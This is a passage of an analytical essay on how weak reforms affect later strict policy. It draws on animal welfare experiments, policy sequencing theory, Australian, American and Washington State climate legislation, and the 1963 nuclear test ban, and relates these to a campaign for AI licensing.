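The animal movement has a dispute much like the one over published plans. Some campaigners want farm animals kept in larger cages or without cages, while others want to end animal farming. The abolitionist philosopher Gary Francione argues that welfare reforms make people more comfortable with using animals. Harris, Ladak and Mathur (2022), in *The Effects of Exposure to Information About Animal Welfare Reforms*, tested whether news of reforms has that effect.

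Researchers randomly assigned 1,520 Americans to read about companies' promises to buy only cage-free eggs, the battery cages that egg producers use now, or traffic jams. Participants then answered five questions, including whether they would support bans on slaughterhouses and factory farming. On a seven-point scale, opposition to animal farming was 0.14 points higher among those who read about the reforms than among those who read about traffic. The plausible range runs from a loss of 0.07 points to a gain of 0.35, so the difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore found no sign that reading about the reforms builds support for abolition, but it makes a large loss of support unlikely, at least right after reading.

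People who read about the reforms were also less likely to believe that farmers treat their animals well, the opposite of what Francione feared. They were more optimistic about further change and slightly more supportive of further welfare reforms, by 0.19 points. That last result only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers hadn't planned the test in advance. If the effect is real, a weak measure may build support for the next modest step but not for the final demand. Published plans might then make outside audits easier to win, but not licences.

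Reading about current battery cages raised opposition to animal farming by 0.23 points, which was statistically significant. The effect didn't differ reliably from that of reading about reforms, but it suggests that campaigners lose nothing by describing remaining problems instead of celebrating improvements. Sentience Institute, a research group that studies social movements, reports that most researchers in animal advocacy expect welfare reforms to produce momentum rather than complacency, a view the experiment supports only modestly.

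### Policy sequencing

Besides changing opinions, an early climate law can create companies that profit from the policy, make compliance cheaper and give officials experience running a programme. Policy sequencing is the idea that governments can pass measures in an order that makes each one easier to tighten. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues set out the theory in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017) and published a journal version, *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, in 2018. They describe four barriers to strict rules: high costs, opposition from established interests, weak institutions, and the fear that other places will benefit without doing their share. An early measure is a stepping stone if it lowers the barrier holding back the next one.

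Germany is one of their main examples. In 2000 it guaranteed producers of renewable electricity a fixed long-term price and access to the grid. At the time, solar power needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour, and Germany aimed to get 20% of its electricity from renewables by 2020. The guarantee attracted new manufacturers and investors, who became a political counterweight to the large utilities. As costs fell, the government raised the 2020 target to 30% in the late 2000s, and by 2012 it was aiming for at least 80% by 2050.

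The early design also drew public criticism, because the surcharge that paid for the policy rose from €35.9 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.7 in 2013. The government changed the support scheme in 2014, and auctions began to set the level of support in 2017. By 2016 the government had also exempted more than 2,100 energy-intensive companies, which used about a quarter of the country's electricity, from all or part of the surcharge. The exemptions weakened the policy but probably kept these companies from fighting it.

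Pahle and colleagues say that to show one law led to another, a researcher has to identify the barrier, explain how the first law lowered it, and show that the stricter law followed as a result. They admit this is very difficult. In Germany's case, world markets eventually drove much of the fall in solar costs. They chose Germany and California because both were leaders in climate policy, so their examples can't show how often an early measure leads nowhere. They also warn of "bad" lock-in, in which an early policy hinders a better one, for example because the recipients of a subsidy defend it.

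In *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) studied a wider group, the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters, and found a consistent pattern of policy sequences leading towards carbon pricing. But governments may simply pass easy policies before hard ones, which would produce the same order even if the early policies did nothing to help the later ones.

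Some evidence also comes from voters. In *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy*, Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues (2023) surveyed Swiss voters just before a June 2021 referendum in which a climate law was narrowly rejected. Voters who thought that earlier climate measures had worked were more willing to accept higher carbon prices. Support for carbon prices on transport was also higher where there were more charging stations for electric cars. The researchers couldn't randomly assign beliefs about past measures, so people who already liked climate policy may have judged those measures more kindly.

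A charging station makes a carbon tax cheaper to live with, while the nudge only gave people a reason to think they could do without one. This difference may explain why the Swiss result seems to contradict the American experiments, in which people supported the tax more after learning that the nudge did little. Published plans are like the charging station if they teach companies and officials how to assess a model's safety, a skill a licensing system would need. They are more like the nudge if they are mostly public relations.

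Sequencing has critics, and the last step may still be unpopular. In a large German survey experiment, learning about more ambitious EU climate policies reduced people's support, especially when the description emphasised rising carbon prices. Those who benefit from an early step can also lose that benefit. Montfort and colleagues described the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidised clean energy, as a possible first step towards stricter policy, but Congress cut many of its subsidies short in 2025. In *Laying Green Groundwork*, the sociologist Driscoll (2025) still makes a case for sequencing in the United States.

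### What is known about AI rules

Nobody seems to have tested whether learning about a weak AI law changes support for a strong one. An AI safety writer who briefly reviewed the evidence from other fields found it inconclusive. Recent surveys measure what people want, but not how passing a law would change it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in seven countries on average preferred safety to innovation, and government regulation to regulation by private bodies.

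A law requiring companies to publish safety plans might drain support for licences if reassuring plans led people to trust the companies more. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found in a 2023 American survey that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. The two surveys asked different questions in different places, and neither can show what would happen if trust rose. An experiment could test this cheaply by telling some participants that the law had passed, telling others that it had passed but nobody checks the plans, and asking everyone whether they support licences.

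### What decides the direction

The way supporters present a weaker measure seems to matter a lot. The nudge stopped reducing support for the tax once people knew how little the nudge would do. Critics of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground similarly argue that the public mistook a partial ban for a solution. Sponsors have good reasons to oversell a bill, and a group that endorses it may feel obliged to do the same. The licensing group would do better to insist on its own wording and keep describing what the bill leaves out.

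Whether a weak measure builds support also depends on who benefits from it and who administers it. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) recommends that first climate policies build new interest groups and win over existing ones. Published plans do little of this, because no industry makes money from their publication. Required outside audits would create auditors with an interest in stricter rules, and a state office with its own staff would create officials who know where the law falls short. If the group can win only one amendment, it might choose one that creates a lasting supporter over one that makes the plans slightly longer. But new beneficiaries can also obstruct stronger measures. Auditors who earn their living from a weak scheme may oppose licences that would make their work unnecessary.

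A preemption clause can outweigh both of these, because it blocks state licensing however much public support grows. The number of companies a measure covers may matter too. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* found that voluntary environmental programmes reduced demand for strict rules only when nearly all companies joined. A legal duty on every frontier developer might also satisfy the public, because it leaves no obvious holdouts.

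### From survey answers to legislation

Surveys are better at finding complacency than momentum. Participants can feel within minutes that a problem is under control, but building a solar industry or training regulators takes far longer than a survey. Histories of policy tend to find momentum, because researchers notice a first step when a second one follows and may never study the laws that led to nothing further. These differences in method may explain part of the disagreement between the two kinds of research.

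Support in surveys can also be shallow. Earlier polls found that about 39% to 43% of Americans supported banning slaughterhouses, but when Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* showed 700 people arguments for and against a ban, support was 7.9%. A gain or loss of a few points in support for licences might disappear in the same way once companies began to campaign. Legislators also respond to donors, party leaders and a crowded calendar. A committee that spent last year on an AI bill may refuse to spend this year on another, even if every member still favours licences.

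The timing is worse for campaigners who think the danger is close. Complacency can begin the day the governor signs the bill, while Germany's guarantee of 2000 took about a decade to lead to much stricter targets. A group that expects irreversible harm within five years can't count on a new agency or industry to win licences for it in that time.

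## Climate laws that some environmentalists refused to back

Unlike the licensing group, the Australian Greens had votes in a legislature. In 2009 the small party held five Senate seats and wanted much deeper cuts in greenhouse gas emissions than Kevin Rudd's Labor government proposed. That December it helped defeat the government's main climate bill. The Senate publishes how each senator votes, so anyone can work out whether the Greens' refusal decided the result. In two American disputes over climate law, most of those who refused were groups outside the legislature, and their influence is harder to measure.

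### The Australian scheme

The bill would have created the Carbon Pollution Reduction Scheme, a cap-and-trade market in emissions permits. New Matilda's *The Politics Of Carbon And The Price Of Doing What's Right* (2014) describes the targets. Australia would cut emissions by at least 5% from 2000 levels by 2020, or by 15% under certain conditions. In May 2009 Rudd and his climate minister, Penny Wong, added a 25% target that would apply only if the world agreed on an ambitious deal.

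The Southern Cross Climate Coalition, which included the Australian Conservation Foundation, WWF, the Climate Institute and the main trade union body, accepted that offer. According to Rudd's *Environmental Law Reform*, two-thirds of voters also supported the scheme when the Senate took its final vote. The Greens therefore broke with several of their usual allies as well as with Labor. But in *Fact versus fear*, a speech on the vote's tenth anniversary, Labor frontbencher Conroy complained that environmental groups had campaigned against the scheme too.

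### Were the Greens pivotal?

The Senate voted on the scheme twice. Parliament of Australia's *Journals of the Senate* (2009) lists 30 senators in favour and 42 against, including all five Greens, in the 13 August vote. The government then negotiated a new version with Malcolm Turnbull, who led the Liberals, the larger party in the opposition Coalition. The Senate rejected that version by 41 to 33 on 2 December. The news agency AAP reported that the Greens again voted against it, while two Liberals, Sue Boyce and Judith Troeth, broke with their party and voted with the government.

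| | Actual vote (for–against) | If the five Greens had voted in favour | If the absent senators had also voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | 30–42 | 35–37 | 37–39 |
| December 2009 | 33–41 | 38–36 | 39–37 |

The Greens could have saved the bill in December but not in August. The absences don't change this, because the two missing senators' votes would have cancelled each other out. They Vote For You's *Carbon Pollution Reduction Scheme Bill 2009*, a page on a site that tracks Australian parliamentary votes, puts attendance at 97%, which matches 74 of the 76 senators. Labor held 32 seats and cast 31 votes in December, so one of the absent senators was from Labor and the other was an opponent.

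The December calculation assumes that Boyce and Troeth would still have crossed the floor if their votes had been decisive. A tied vote fails in the Senate, so if one of them had voted with her party, the result would have been 37–37 and the bill would still have failed. Conroy says that both senators wanted the scheme to pass and that the Greens invented the idea that the two would have backed down, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

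Other evidence partly supports him. Both senators had voted against the scheme in August, so their support was not unconditional. But in December they voted for it, defying a leader who had taken over the party the day before. The bill's defeat surprised nobody, according to Sustainability Matters' *ETS defeated* (2009), and their colleagues would have pressed them much harder if it had been about to pass. Still, politicians who anger their party over a doomed bill probably want it to become law, so the Greens' votes probably decided the outcome.

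The Greens' votes on Australia's emissions trading scheme became decisive only the day before the Senate vote. Labor had reached a deal with Malcolm Turnbull, the Liberal leader, on 23 November 2009, and while it held, the government didn't need the Greens. Crabb (2019) describes how the deal collapsed in *The Day That Plunged Australia's Climate Policy Into 10 Years Of Inertia*. Andrew Robb, a Liberal on sick leave, came back to attack it at a party meeting, and on 1 December Tony Abbott, who opposed the scheme, beat Turnbull for the leadership by one vote. A group that opposes a weak bill in protest, expecting others to pass it, can find overnight that its votes decide whether the bill passes.

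### Enough votes to block, too few to strengthen

The Greens could defeat the bill, but they probably couldn't have passed a stricter one. Labor's 32 senators and the five Greens made 37, and a bill needed 39 votes in a full chamber. Nick Xenophon, an independent, had voted for a Greens amendment on targets in August, so he might have been the 38th vote. The last would have had to be Steve Fielding, whom Labor regarded as a climate sceptic, or a Liberal. The Liberals Boyce and Troeth had backed the bill only after Labor offered industry more compensation, which was one of the Greens' objections.

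Each side blames the other for the lack of a deal. Rudd told Crabb that the Greens had demanded a 40% cut so that negotiations would fail, and that he turned to the Liberals only afterwards. *The Greens and CPRS*, a page on the Australian Greens' website, says that Labor refused even to talk. Burgmann (2023) also writes that Rudd's government did not seek the Greens' backing.

In their August amendment, the Greens asked for a cut of at least 25% below 1990 levels whatever other countries did, and a willingness to go to 40% as part of a global treaty. This was less extreme than Rudd remembers, but it lost by 66 to 6, with Labor and the Coalition both voting against it. The Greens may have been open to a compromise between 5% and 25%, but there were very few votes for one.

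### Targets, compensation and lock-in

The Greens thought the 5% target was far too low, and they objected to the billions of dollars in assistance for coal companies and other heavy polluters. Wong later conceded part of their point on the target. In an interview quoted by New Matilda, she said she probably should have pushed for a 25% option when the government first designed the scheme.

Their most important argument was that the scheme would obstruct stricter rules later. Bob Brown, the party's leader, wrote that no government could have tightened it without paying the worst polluters enormous compensation. His successor, Christine Milne, argued in 2013 that the scheme would by then have produced a carbon price below A$1 a tonne, with no way to raise the target. If they were right, passing the bill would have made strict rules more expensive for every later government, and waiting could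 make sense, as in the two-period bargaining model.

The price prediction is plausible, because companies could have met their obligations with cheap permits from abroad, and prices for those permits collapsed in the years after the vote. The claim about the target is too strong, because the scheme would have raised the target under certain conditions, up to a limit of 25%. A future government would probably have had trouble going beyond 25%, but it would at least have had a working scheme to amend.

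### The missing 200 million tonnes

Labor has long said that the Greens' vote against the scheme led to more than 200 million tonnes of avoidable emissions in Australia. Conroy puts the figure at 218 million tonnes between 2010 and 2020. He calculated that the scheme would have held 2020 emissions to 459 million tonnes, instead of the 540 million the government was then projecting.

In a speech that same week, *Young and old people are feeling the stress of climate change inaction*, Labor senator McCarthy instead gave a range for 2020 of 27 million to 81 million tonnes. If emissions in 2000 were about 540 million tonnes, those figures match the scheme's targets of 5% and 15% cuts respectively. Conroy's total therefore assumes that the government would have tripled its minimum target. He says so himself, arguing that international action before the 2015 Paris climate conference would have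 triggered the increase. If the ten-year total shrank in the same proportion, the guaranteed 5% target would have saved about 73 million tonnes, out of more than 5 billion that Australia emitted over the decade.

Even that smaller saving might have happened abroad. If companies had bought foreign permits, Australia would have counted those cuts toward its target while its own emissions fell less. The Greens reject Labor's figure for another reason. They say the law they negotiated in 2011 was better and would have kept cutting emissions if Abbott hadn't repealed it.

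Labor's figure also depends on the scheme surviving Abbott. Rudd thinks it would have, and Turnbull has told associates that it would have become "part of the fiscal furniture", like Australia's sales tax. They may be right, but the scheme was due to start in July 2011, only a year before the later law took effect. It would also have passed with just two Coalition votes, the day after the Coalition's largest party had chosen a leader who opposed it. Its advantages over the later law were that more voters supported it and that Labor had promised emissions trading before the 2007 election.

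Labor then made its own mistakes. According to Taylor (2009), the second defeat allowed Rudd to call an early election and, if he won, pass the bills at a joint sitting of both houses. He chose not to, and in 2010 he and three senior ministers proposed a two-year delay instead, which he now calls a serious miscalculation. Conroy thinks Labor should have called the election. The Greens' refusal was probably enough to defeat the bills that day, but the government still had a way to pass them.

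### A better law that lasted two years

The Greens won a record 12% of the vote in the 2010 election. Labor lost its majority, and Julia Gillard, who had replaced Rudd as prime minister, needed the Greens and several independents to stay in office. They negotiated a new carbon price. They Vote For You's *Clean Energy Bill 2011 and related bills* (2011) records all nine Greens senators voting for it that November, less than two years after the party helped to defeat the first scheme.

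The new law was no stricter on the measures that the Greens had criticised most. Rudd and Conroy both point out that its 2020 target was the same as the old scheme's, and Conroy adds that it gave more assistance to coal-fired power stations, steelmakers and underground coal mines. But the Greens won a tougher target for 2050 and an independent authority to advise on tightening the limit, which partly answered their worry about lock-in. They also won two public bodies to fund clean energy, the Clean Energy Finance Corporation and the Australian Renewable Energy Agency.

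The carbon price took effect in July 2012. By then Abbott had spent more than a year campaigning against it as a tax that Gillard had promised not to introduce, and Rudd reports that 63% of Australians opposed it. Abbott won the 2013 election, and Parliament repealed the price in July 2014, but the two funding bodies survived. The Australian Greens credit their package with bringing more than A$20 billion to over 600 energy projects.

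The fact check *Anthony Albanese says emissions fell just 1 per cent under the Coalition* found that Australia's emissions fell 14.4% under the last Labor government, but only 1.4% from then until December 2019. The carbon price can't account for most of the earlier drop, because it applied for little more than the last of Labor's six years in office.

The Greens refused in 2009, got a somewhat better law in 2011, and lost most of it in 2014, keeping the parts that spent money. It isn't clear how much of this their refusal caused. Some of the extra votes they won in 2010 may have come from people who admired their stand, but Labor's decision to postpone its own scheme also drove voters away from Labor. Nobody in December 2009 could have counted on a parliament in which Labor depended on the Greens.

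The refusal also didn't create the public demand for stronger action that Brown, according to Rudd, had expected. The share of Australians who supported urgent climate action fell from 68% in 2007 to 36% in 2012. Rudd blames much of this drop on the disappointing UN climate conference in Copenhagen, which began five days after the Senate vote.

### A weak target that grew

Rudd contrasts the scheme with Australia's Renewable Energy Target, which requires large buyers of electricity to get some of it from renewable sources. A Liberal environment minister, Robert Hill, introduced the target in 2000 at 2%. Critics on the left called it an "environmental monstrosity" and demanded a higher target, but the 2% target passed without their support. In 2009 Labor raised it to 20% with the Coalition's support, and one conservative senator praised the increase for building on his own side's legacy. Abbott's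 government later attacked the target, which survived in reduced form, and renewables now supply about 40% of Australia's electricity.

This is a good example of policy sequencing, though Rudd wrote his account partly to defend his preference for compromise, and falling solar and wind prices also explain much of the growth. But the history weakens the argument that a weak law doesn't lead to further action, at least when the law creates an industry that wants more laws like it. The 2009 scheme would have put a price on pollution and might not have created an industry as supportive of further laws.

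### What the Greens did with their votes in 2022 and 2023

Labor returned to power in 2022 and proposed to cut emissions by 43% by 2030. The Greens wanted a far larger cut, but The Conversation's *The Greens have backed Labor's 43% target* reports that they agreed to vote for it while their leader, Adam Bandt, kept attacking Labor for refusing to stop new coal and gas projects.

The Greens next had to decide whether to back changes to the Safeguard Mechanism, which limits the emissions of Australia's largest industrial sites. Labor wanted to tighten it in 2023, and the Coalition refused to help, although the Grattan Institute noted that the plan built on the Coalition's own policy. The Greens said they would support the changes only if the government banned new coal and gas developments. They didn't get the ban, but according to Burgmann they did get a limit on how much pollution companies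 could write off with offsets (credits for cutting emissions elsewhere), and tests for new coal and gas projects that count their emissions from the start.

The Greens held deciding votes in both 2009 and 2023, but in 2023 Labor had no deal with the Coalition to fall back on, and the Greens were willing to drop their main condition. They got amendments within months, without first defeating the bill. Labor had spent fourteen years blaming the Greens for the 2009 vote, and ministers asked publicly whether the party would behave better this time. Their reputation for voting against the 2009 bill may have made their threat to refuse more believable.

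The Greens still disagree about when to accept a compromise. According to The Point's *A neoliberal response to a crisis caused by neoliberalism* (2026), their leader, Larissa Waters, backed a Labor plan in September 2026 to award carbon credits for protecting native forests. Three Greens senators voted to block it but lost, 34 to 27. Two of them warned that governments might never again create a national park unless someone could make money from its carbon or biodiversity.

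### The American climate bill of 2009

In June 2009, the US House of Representatives passed a bill by Henry Waxman and Edward Markey that would have cut emissions to 17% below 2005 levels by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. Like the Australian scheme, it would have created a market in permits. Its sponsors had won over members from coal and farm states by giving away most of the permits at first and letting companies use large quantities of offsets.

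Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the consumer group Public Citizen opposed the bill as too weak. So did the climate scientist James Hansen, who wanted a rising fee on carbon with the money returned to the public. Other large environmental groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, had helped shape the bill in a partnership with major companies and campaigned for it.

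The opponents could point to clauses in the bill that would have blocked stronger rules. One would have stopped the Environmental Protection Agency from using parts of the Clean Air Act to regulate greenhouse gases. Another would have suspended state emissions markets from 2012 to 2017, a temporary form of preemption. A group that expected the national market to fail had good reason to worry about losing these alternatives.

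TheClean.org, a coalition of grassroots groups, also argued that if Congress passed a weak law and politicians celebrated it as a victory, the public would think the problem was solved and stop pushing. Researchers later looked for this complacency in survey experiments, but the coalition worried about activists as well as voters.

That prediction can't be tested because the bill failed, but the failure didn't produce the opposite result at first. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who worried at least a fair amount about global warming fell from about two-thirds in 2008 to about half in 2011. The recession and growing Republican hostility to climate policy probably explain most of that fall. Large protests followed, against the Keystone XL oil pipeline from 2011 and in New York in 2014, but they didn't lead to a national cap on emissions.

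### Did the American refusers matter?

The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212, so four members switching from yes to no would have defeated it. The groups that thought it too weak came nowhere near persuading four, although a better organised campaign might have. Dennis Kucinich, a left-wing Democrat from Ohio, voted no because he thought the bill too weak, but most of the 44 Democrats who opposed it came from conservative, coal-producing or industrial districts.

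The Senate never voted on the bill. Democrats held at most 60 seats, the number needed to overcome a filibuster, and several Democrats from coal and manufacturing states were unwilling to support a cap. Lindsey Graham, the one Republican who helped negotiate a Senate version, withdrew in April 2010, and the Democratic leadership gave up that July. An endorsement from Greenpeace would have done little to reassure senators who feared higher electricity prices.

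In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed the failure on the bill's supporters, who relied on bargains with companies in Washington while Republicans turned sharply against climate policy and conservative activists punished anyone who cooperated. The supporters had too little organisation around the country to push back. Groups that thought the bill too weak play little part in her explanation.

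Skocpol compared the climate campaign with the campaign for President Obama's health reform, which became law in 2010. A large coalition called Health Care for America Now organised in many states for health reform, demanded a public insurance plan, and kept supporting the bill after Congress removed that plan. Health reform differed in many ways, and some Democrats had wanted it for decades. But the comparison suggests that the climate bill lacked a strong left wing that asked for more and still worked for its passage, and refusing to endorse a bill doesn't create one.

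In December 2009, the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins proposed an alternative bill that would have auctioned all the permits and sent most of the money directly to the public. Skocpol favoured this approach because households receiving cheques would have had a reason to defend the law. The bill was closer to what Hansen wanted, but it never came to a vote either. Critics who hoped for something better than the House bill therefore had a serious proposal but lacked the majority to pass it.

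The opponents kept the Clean Air Act, which Obama's officials used in 2015 to set limits for power stations. The Supreme Court suspended those limits in 2016, and they never took effect. Congress didn't pass a major climate law until the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, thirteen years after the House vote. That law spent hundreds of billions of dollars on clean energy but set no national cap on emissions.

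The delay may have done less harm in the early years than it seems. American emissions in 2020 were about a fifth below their 2005 level, which met the failed bill's target for that year. They fell because power companies had replaced coal with cheap gas and then the pandemic reduced travel and industry. The larger loss was the bill's limit on emissions, which would have tightened every year until 2050. But the environmentalists who refused to back the bill weren't pivotal, so they could have prevented little of that loss.

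### Washington State's carbon tax

Voters in Washington State voted on a carbon tax, Initiative 732, in November 2016. Carbon Washington, a group founded by the economist Yoram Bauman, had collected the signatures to put it on the ballot. The initiative would have taxed carbon dioxide at $15 a ton in 2017 and $25 in 2018, with gradual increases after that. The state would have used the money to cut its sales tax, reduce taxes on manufacturers and pay rebates to low-income workers. Bauman hoped the plan would appeal to conservatives because it wouldn't enlarge the government.

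Many groups that wanted climate action refused to support it. They wanted the revenue spent on clean energy and on helping the communities that suffered most from pollution, and some organisations representing people of colour objected that nobody had consulted them properly on the design. State analysts also expected the swap to lose money. An alliance of environmental groups, unions and community organisations had been planning its own measure, and talks on combining the two had failed.

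The Sierra Club, one of the country's largest environmental groups, took a "do not support" position, which stopped short of opposition. The state labour council and Front and Centered, a coalition of communities of colour, opposed the initiative. It lost with 40.7% of the vote.

The alliance put its own measure, Initiative 1631, on the ballot in 2018. It would have charged a carbon fee of $15 a ton from 2020, rising by $2 a year plus inflation, and spent the money on clean energy, forests and affected communities. Most of the groups that had withheld support in 2016 campaigned for it. Oil companies spent more than $30 million against it, and voters rejected it by 56.6% to 43.4%.

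The 2018 vote is the best evidence on whether the groups that refused to back Initiative 732 caused its defeat in 2016. Initiative 732 needed another 9.3% of voters to pass, or nearly one in six of those who voted against it. Those groups backed the 2018 initiative, but the yes share rose by only 2.7 points. The comparison is imperfect because the 2018 initiative faced a far more expensive opposition campaign and offered less to conservatives. Even so, the refusals probably didn't decide the 2016 result.

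The economists Soren Anderson, Ioana Marinescu and Boris Shor reached a compatible conclusion in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, a study of both votes. They found that ideology explained about 90% of the variation in results between precincts. Conservatives preferred the 2016 tax swap and liberals the 2018 spending plan, so each design lost some of the voters that the other attracted. They estimated that the campaigns cut support for a carbon tax by 20 percentage points. An endorsement from the Sierra Club might have won back a little of that support among liberals, but it might have made conservatives more wary.

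### What came after the two defeats

In 2021, the state legislature passed the Climate Commitment Act, which limits the state's total emissions and makes large polluters buy permits, many of them at auction. The system started in January 2023, five and a half years after the first tax would have begun. At the first auction, permits sold for $48.50 a ton, nearly twice the rate Initiative 732 proposed for 2018.

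Five years after the groups refused to back the 2016 measure, they had a stricter law that also gave them much of what they had asked for. The state spends the auction revenue on climate projects, and at least 35% of the investment has to benefit communities especially vulnerable to pollution. Front and Centered still opposed the law because it thought trading would let companies keep polluting poor neighbourhoods.

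The refusal in 2016 may have helped sustain the demand for spending, since nobody could claim that the tax swap had united the climate movement. But the groups could have endorsed the tax and kept asking for investment, and the initiative would probably have lost anyway. Larger Democratic majorities in the legislature did more to make the 2021 law possible, as did the support of BP, which had spent about $13 million against the 2018 initiative.

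In 2024, opponents put a repeal of the law on the ballot, blaming it for high petrol prices. Voters rejected the repeal by 62% to 38%, a much better result for carbon pricing than in 2016 or 2018. In those earlier votes, voting no had kept the state without a carbon price, but now it kept the law and the bus services and clean energy projects it was already funding. Because the law was already in place, voters' caution about change helped its supporters for the first time.

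## Arms treaties: partial bans accepted and refused

A treaty binds only the governments that join it, whereas Washington's climate law binds every large polluter in the state, including companies that fought the earlier carbon taxes. This weakens most arms treaties, because countries that rely on a weapon tend to stay out, but it also lets willing governments adopt a strict rule without the others. Campaigners who reject a weak treaty may therefore still get a strong one with fewer members. The licensing group doesn't have this option when it rejects a bill, because a minority of legislators can't pass a law on their own. The closest equivalent within a country is a state passing its own law when the national legislature won't act, but a preemption clause can block that.

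A treaty with fewer members isn't always worth having. A nuclear test ban in 1963 would have been pointless without the United States and the Soviet Union, and campaigners accepted a partial ban that included both.

### The test ban of 1963

American and Soviet nuclear tests in the 1950s spread fallout around the world. By 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bones, was turning up in American wheat and milk. Late that year, 77% of Americans wanted to extend a temporary halt to testing, according to the historian Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984). The most important campaign group was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE).

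From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the talks failed over inspections. Underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, at first about 20 times a year. President Kennedy was eventually willing to consider six or even five visits, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three.

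The gap looks small, but Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies. America's most senior military officers, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to keep testing, and their opposition could have sunk a treaty in the Senate. In July 1963 the three governments set aside the question of underground tests and within weeks agreed to ban the rest. The treaty, as summarised in the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed underground tests if no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

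Campaigners helped to bring this about. Norman Cousins, SANE's co-chair, wrote part of the June 1963 speech that persuaded Khrushchev to reopen talks, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World*. If SANE had held out for a full ban, it would have had to change the minds of Khrushchev and the Joint Chiefs, over whom it had little influence.

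### As many tests, much less fallout

The treaty moved testing underground but did not slow it down. By the yearly counts in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, countries averaged about 46 nuclear tests a year from 1951 to 1963 and about 49 a year from 1964 to 1992. The totals, 600 tests up to the end of 1963 and 1,456 afterwards, make the treaty look worse than it was because the second period was much longer.

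Boyer points out that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 (229) than in the five years before (153), but the temporary halt covered more than half of the earlier period. It is harder to answer his other criticism, that both superpowers became good at underground testing, with some American tests fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout because its three original members, which had exploded 455 devices in the atmosphere, stopped testing there. France and China refused to sign and continued atmospheric testing, and some underground tests leaked radioactive material. But France moved its tests underground after 1974, under pressure from its Pacific neighbours, and China held its last atmospheric test in 1980. The treaty may have influenced both countries by making atmospheric tests look unacceptable.

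Burr and Montford call the treaty a significant success for public health. They cite a 2001 study by American health agencies that tentatively estimated fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States alone. If the superpowers had kept testing in the open air while campaigners waited for a full ban, more people would have died.

### Did the treaty drain public pressure?

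In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16% did. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, disbanded after only 25 delegates came in the spring of 1964. Magazines published far fewer articles on nuclear weapons. Activism stayed weak for more than a decade, whereas the survey experiments on foreclosure measured complacency over a few minutes.

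The treaty can't explain all of this. The two polls were six years apart, and the Cuban missile crisis and a thaw in the Cold War came between them. Boyer thinks people had some reason to be less afraid, because war had become less likely even as the arsenals grew. He also blames publicity promoting peaceful nuclear power, and the growing complexity of nuclear strategy, which discouraged ordinary people from taking part. The Vietnam War also soon drew much of the peace movement's attention.

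But the treaty did remove the visible part of the problem. Many parents had joined the campaign because they feared fallout was contaminating their children's milk, and they had less reason to stay once the fallout stopped. Foreign Policy In Focus agrees that public pressure fell for this reason, though it still calls the treaty a turning point. A full ban would also have ended the fallout and probably lost the same supporters, leaving fewer people to campaign for cuts in the weapons themselves. Refusing the partial ban to keep parents angry and the movement strong would have left children exposed to fallout.

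The physicist Bernard Feld, whom Boyer quotes, called the treaty an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster". The first description is fair, but the second holds only if something better was available in 1963, and the record of the inspection talks gives little reason to think it was.

The diplomatic gains are less certain than the gains in health. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. But some of his advisers doubted that the test ban could stop new nuclear powers, since they too could test underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 probably did more to limit the spread, though the test ban may have made it easier to negotiate by showing that the superpowers could agree on something.

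### The full ban, 33 years later

The partial ban did give campaigners a legal way to seek a full one. It allowed members to propose amendments, and in January 1991 a group of non-nuclear countries used this clause to convene a conference on turning the treaty into a full ban. The United States opposed the change and, like the other two original members, could veto any amendment.

A full ban became possible after the Cold War. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, formal negotiations began in 1994, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. The change in relations between the superpowers explains the timing better than any revival of public pressure, so it is hard to argue that the 1963 treaty caused much of the delay.

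India then refused the full ban as too weak, objecting that the text set no deadline for nuclear disarmament. It blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where every member has a veto. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty takes effect only if 44 named countries, including India, ratify it, so the vote didn't get around India's refusal. India tested nuclear weapons less than two years later, which suggests that it also wanted to stay free to test.

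The treaty still lacks ratification by nine of the 44 countries. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, the Arms Control Association credits the treaty with a strong norm against testing. In October 2025, it counted ten tests since the treaty opened for signature, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea, the most recent in September 2017.

### The landmine protocol of 1996

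Landmine campaigners also faced a forum in which every country had a veto, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has separate protocols for particular weapons, and its members decide by consensus. In the mid-1990s they renegotiated its weak rules on mines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, founded by six organisations in 1992, wanted a complete ban on antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them.

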